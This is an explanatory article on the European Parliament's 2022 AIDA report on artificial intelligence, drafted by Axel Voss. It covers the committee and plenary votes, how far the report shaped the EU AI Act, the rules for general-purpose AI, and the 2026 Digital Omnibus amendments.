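AIDA adopted the report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. All participating members from the EPP, the S&D, Renew Europe and the Greens voted for it, as did two MEPs who belonged to no group. Both members of The Left voted against. The abstentions came from the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and the far-right Identity and Democracy (ID).

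The plenary voted on 3 May, after deciding on some further amendments. HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* gives these results for the resolution as a whole:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 132 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew Europe | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 63 | 0 | 2 |
| ID | 22 | 2 | 34 |
| ECR | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| The Left | 0 | 26 | 8 |
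| No group | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total** | **495** | **34** | **102** |

The EPP, the S&D, Renew Europe and the Greens cast 445 of the 495 votes in favour. Seven months earlier, nearly the whole EPP had voted against the other three groups on police AI. They could agree this time partly because the negotiators had left out facial recognition and the revision of the GDPR, so the size of the majority is weak evidence of what Parliament thought about either issue.

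The groups that withheld support had opposite concerns. In the February debate, Barrena asked for "higher standards" and more safeguards for democracy, while Geert Bourgeois, a Belgian member of the ECR, warned that "we should not over-regulate" companies. In March, Barrena voted against the report and Bourgeois abstained. Both had been commenting on an unfinished text, so their remarks are only a guide to why their groups voted as they did. ID was less united than either group. All three of its committee members had abstained, but in the plenary more than a third of its members who voted supported the resolution.

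### Was Voss "tech-friendly"?

The label fits Voss's views on data protection and pre-market product checks, but it fits much less well elsewhere in the draft, where he asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, and for tougher action against dominant companies. He was at least as harsh on the large platforms as his critics were. He wrote that the platforms' knowledge of people's identities and past decisions challenged the sovereignty of states and "the foundations of our democratic systems". The committee's version says only that such profiling "poses risks" to them.

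In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, but in 2025 it decided to withdraw the proposal. Voss and Benifei, who had been on opposite sides over much of the AIDA draft, wrote a joint letter that year seeking to revive it. They already had some common ground on this, because the AIDA committee had welcomed the Commission's plan for such a law and Voss had preferred liability to checks in advance.

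Voss then challenged the technology industry over copyright. Companies train generative AI, which produces text, images or music, on large numbers of copyrighted works, and many authors and publishers want to be paid. Voss was rapporteur for an own-initiative report on the issue, and by September 2025 MEPs had tabled at least 370 amendments to his draft. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Benifei among the eight Socialists who signed the first amendment. Parliament adopted the report in March 2026 despite the industry's objections.

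Voss's position on copyright matched the one he took in 2019, when he also sided with rights holders against technology companies. He has consistently been more willing to restrict companies to protect people who own creative works or have suffered damage than to protect people whose personal data the companies use.

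## Did the report influence the AI Act?

The report probably influenced the AI Act only slightly. Most of Voss's successful demands were already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021 or were shared by national governments and other MEPs. Voss had more effect through his later work on the law itself. In 2026 the EU changed the AI Act in ways that resemble his draft report, but the pressure for those changes built up after 2022.

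### How close were the two files?

Colleagues accused Voss of trying to link the AIDA report to the AI Act. According to Bertuzzi, however, several parliamentary officials warned in March 2022 against exaggerating the connection. They expected much tougher negotiations on the law.

Voss wanted to link his AIDA report to the AI Act. On his website, he presented it together with a list of problems in the Act, such as overlaps with EU laws on medical devices and machinery. He also warned that more than 10% of all AI systems would fall under the Act. When Mangin asked him in spring 2022 whether the groups could agree on the Act, he replied that Europe might "become a kind of colony", a warning the AIDA negotiators had just removed from his draft.

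The same people also worked on both texts. Tudorache, AIDA's chair, led Parliament's work on the AI Act for the civil liberties committee, and Benifei led it for the internal market committee. In *Europäische Souveränität*, Voss's head of office, Zenner, lists both the AI Act and the AIDA resolution among his key files. These people knew each other's arguments whether or not anyone reread the AIDA report, so its effect is hard to isolate.

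The timing suggests that the AIDA report had little effect. Benifei and Tudorache, the AI Act's two lead negotiators, were already moving the law towards the rights-first side in their draft, which became public on 21 April 2022, twelve days before the plenary adopted the report. In *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, AlgorithmWatch welcomed the draft as a significant step towards protecting fundamental rights, because it would make organisations tell people when a high-risk system affected them.

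### Voss's part in the negotiations

Voss was the EPP's shadow rapporteur on the AI Act and also wrote the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion. Opinions are usually only advice to the lead committees, but Legal Affairs had exclusive powers over parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament*. The lead committees must accept its amendments to such parts without a vote. Voss was also active in the lead committees. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 491 amendments under his name.

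The committee approved his opinion on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to 1, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). The opinion was a collective text and did not always follow his wishes. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) proposed deleting the exemption for military AI, which Voss had wanted to widen.

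The committee proposed in its opinion that companies make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, which it called AI literacy. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of Parliament's position of June 2023, repeats the committee's wording on AI literacy, including the phrase "proper gender and age balance". Parliament also adopted the opinion's six general principles for AI and a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The final Act includes the literacy duty and a right to an explanation, but the principles appear only in its preamble.

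These provisions did not come from the AIDA draft, in which Voss had asked for free courses and public awareness campaigns that would have put no duty on companies. The principles came from an expert group that had advised the Commission in 2019. Voss had also argued in the draft that developers could not always explain a system's decisions. His committee addressed this by letting companies state clearly that a system could not explain its decision.

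### Seven demands compared

The table follows seven of Voss's demands from the Commission's proposal to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

| Voss's demand | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes | Countries may set them up | Countries must set them up | Countries must set them up |
| A board, not an agency | Board | Independent AI Office | Board, plus an AI Office inside the Commission |
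| Exemption for military and national security AI | Military only | Military only | Both |
| The OECD's definition of AI | Definition tied to a list of techniques | Close to the OECD's | Close to the OECD's |
| Less strict rules on "complete and free of errors" data | Strict wording | Softer wording | Softer wording |
| Exclusion for business-to-business AI | No | No | No |
| Live facial recognition for police | Ban with exceptions | Full ban | Ban with exceptions |

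The AIDA report cannot be the source of the sandboxes or the board, because the Commission had proposed both before Voss wrote it. The same is true of his "kill switch", since the Commission's text already required a "stop" button. Parliament did make the sandboxes compulsory, and the AIDA report's support for them may have helped a little.

The sandboxes also gave Voss part of what he wanted on data. In a sandbox, a hospital may train a diagnostic model on scans it took to treat patients, if anonymous or artificial data would not work. It must keep the scans in a protected environment and delete them afterwards. But this exception to purpose limitation was already in the Commission's proposal.

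The proposals for who should sit on the board are the best textual evidence of a link. In his AIDA draft, Voss wanted the board to include the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, the Commission's expert group on AI and three standards organisations. Ten months later his committee proposed all six as permanent observers on the board. The final Act gives all of them except the expert group permanent seats on an advisory forum. The idea probably passed from one of Voss's texts to the other, although others could easily have thought of such obvious bodies to consult.

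Voss could not persuade Parliament to reject a new EU body altogether. Even his own committee wanted the Commission to consider an agency within three years, and in 2023 Parliament voted for an independent AI Office based in Brussels. The final Act put the office inside the Commission, which avoided a separate agency but gave the Commission more power than Voss had suggested.

The definition of AI changed after Voss's draft, so the draft could have influenced it. The Commission had defined AI as software built with any of the techniques on a list, some of them so common that critics feared the law would cover ordinary programs. Voss wanted to follow the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, so that its members would share one definition. Nicola Beer, a German liberal, also proposed replacing the list with the OECD's phrase "machine-based system", as Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola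 BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows. Parliament aligned its definition with the OECD's in June 2023, according to the lawyers' network GALA (2023). Voss was one of several people who wanted this change. He had also told Mangin that the law should focus on systems that learn by themselves, but the final definition covers systems that don't.

The rule on training data changed for similar reasons. Under the final Act, data for high-risk systems must be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The national governments had agreed on this softer rule in December 2022, and Parliament chose comparable wording six months later. Voss had been right that no large data set is free of errors, but anyone who had worked with one would have known this. His committee's opinion proposed no change to the article on data.

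The national security exemption came from the member states' governments, which added it to their position in 2022. Parliament left it out of its position in 2023. The governments had a strong reason of their own to want the exemption, because the EU treaties leave national security to them.

No part of Voss's business-to-business exclusion made it into the AI Act, although his committee had adopted a version of it. The committee limited it to systems that pose no risk to health, safety, the environment or fundamental rights. This limit would have protected job applicants, whose position was unclear in Voss's draft. But it also left very little to exclude, because the exclusion applied only to the duties for high-risk systems, and regulators class a system as high-risk because it can cause such harm.

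Voss's broader aim was to have fewer systems classed as high-risk, and the result was mixed. Parliament lengthened the list, adding systems that help decide who can get health or life insurance and those that recommend posts on major social media platforms. But both Parliament and the governments wanted to exempt listed systems that pose no significant risk. In the interview with Mangin, Voss had suggested a similar test, under which a system would be high-risk only if it had a critical use in a critical area. The final Act exempts, for example, a system that performs a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

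On live facial recognition, the final Act is closer to Voss's position than Parliament's version was. In June 2023 MEPs voted to ban its use in public places without exceptions. They also voted to ban the later analysis of recorded footage, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's permission (Pingen, 2023, *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*). EPP members tried to restore some exceptions for live use but failed. Governments then insisted on exceptions in the final negotiations, and the Act allows police much the same uses as the Commission had proposed, normally with prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. The AIDA report played no part in this because its negotiators had deliberately left the subject out.

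Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, almost the same result as for the AIDA report. The political groups may have learned where they could compromise by negotiating the report. But they had often formed large majorities before, so the similar totals are only weak evidence of this.

### General-purpose AI

Neither Voss nor the MEPs who rewrote his draft foresaw the hardest question of the 2023 negotiations. Voss dismissed general AI as speculative and described existing AI as a "narrow" tool that could only do particular tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) contains the same view with small changes.

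Voss's description of AI was already out of date because it left out systems that were neither narrow nor general. In June 2020 the American company OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple computer code without separate training for each task. Voss could fairly call "general AI" speculative, since the term usually meant AI that matched people at everything, and GPT-3 was far from that.

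These systems are a problem for any law that judges AI by its use, which is the kind of law both Voss and the Commission wanted. The developer of a language model does not know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to assess job applicants. If only the customer has legal duties, the customer may be unable to fulfil them because it does not know how the developer trained and tested the model. If the developer has all the duties, it must prepare for thousands of uses, most of them harmless.

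National governments noticed the problem of general-purpose AI before AIDA did. Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, added an article on it to the draft Act in November 2021, the same month Voss presented his draft report. The article put most of the duties on whoever gave a system a high-risk purpose, rather than on its developer.

Voss helped to fill this gap within four months of the AIDA vote. In September 2022, more than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, his Legal Affairs Committee proposed splitting the duties for general-purpose AI systems. A company that adapted such a system to a specific purpose would become legally responsible for it, but the original developer would still have to meet many of the high-risk requirements if customers might put the system to a high-risk use. The developer would also have to consider foreseeable misuse and give the other company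 the information it needed.

ChatGPT's success made regulating generative AI urgent. In June 2023 Parliament demanded that developers of generative AI disclose when content was AI-generated, prevent illegal content and publish summaries of the copyrighted works used for training. It also wanted developers of the underlying models to assess and reduce risks before release. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models and proposed codes of conduct instead. They feared that binding rules would hurt young European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Voss had made a similar argument about AI in general.

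In December 2023 the two sides agreed on two tiers of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and summarise their training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The AIDA report contained nothing about these models that either side could use.

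### The Digital Omnibus

Many EPP members disliked the final AI Act. According to Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024), Voss wrote a ten-point plan for how the Commission could fix the Act's weaknesses, days before the vote in March 2024, to make it easier for his colleagues to approve the Act. Parliament adopted it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

The Commission reopened the AI Act in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. Voss did not lead this work either. Parliament's rapporteurs on the AI part were Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*.

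The main change delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards and other tools were ready. Parliament's rapporteurs proposed fixed dates instead, which a sporting goods federation welcomed for the sake of legal certainty, according to the European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources*.

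Several other changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) resemble Voss's old complaints:

- **Overlapping laws.** The Commission can switch off AI Act requirements for a product if another EU law protects people equally well. Voss had warned about such overlaps on his website.
- **AI in products.** A system that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, which could make it high-risk. In 2022 Voss had objected to treating car navigation as high-risk.
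- **Bias.** More companies may use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct discrimination. Voss had argued that strict data protection could cause bias.

A revival of the same ideas explains these similarities better than the 2022 report does. The regulation cites late technical standards, slow preparation by national authorities and higher-than-expected compliance costs as reasons for the changes. None of these problems existed in 2022, when there was no AI Act to comply with. The political climate also changed after Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, published his report on Europe's weak competitiveness in September 2024. In a 2025 presentation, even Zenner began his argument with Draghi's report.

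One change weakened a duty Voss had helped to create. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, and must only take measures to support their learning. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that the stricter duty burdened small companies, which is the kind of argument Voss often made.

According to the regulation, the changes do not lower the level of protection. That is hard to accept in the case of the delay, because someone whom a recruitment system wrongly rejects in early 2027 will not have the safeguards that should have applied since August 2026.

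While relaxing other parts of the law, the lawmakers also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on these "nudification" apps also covers general image generators if they can predictably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Voss's draft had discussed deepfakes mainly as a threat to public trust and had not asked for a ban, but by the time the lawmakers acted, the harm had become obvious.

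### The GDPR again

In spring 2022 Voss complained to Mangin that the Commission saw no need to relax the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to do so, in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, companies could rely on a "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without asking for consent, as long as people could object. This is close to the opt-out in Voss's full draft, although he had limited his to AI for the public good.

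A hospital with old chest scans would benefit less than a company with ordinary customer data, because the Commission's new exception for sensitive data is meant for data that ends up in a training set despite efforts to keep it out, and a hospital would be using health data on purpose. The hospital could benefit more from another proposal, which would confirm that reusing data for scientific research is compatible with the purpose it was collected for.

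The Greens and digital rights groups such as EDRi and noyb attacked the package as a rollback of people's rights. The regulation of July 2026 did not settle the dispute over the GDPR proposals, because it amends only the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery. The AIDA report deserves little credit for those proposals, since Parliament removed the call for a GDPR revision before adopting the report, though Voss continued to argue for one under his own name.
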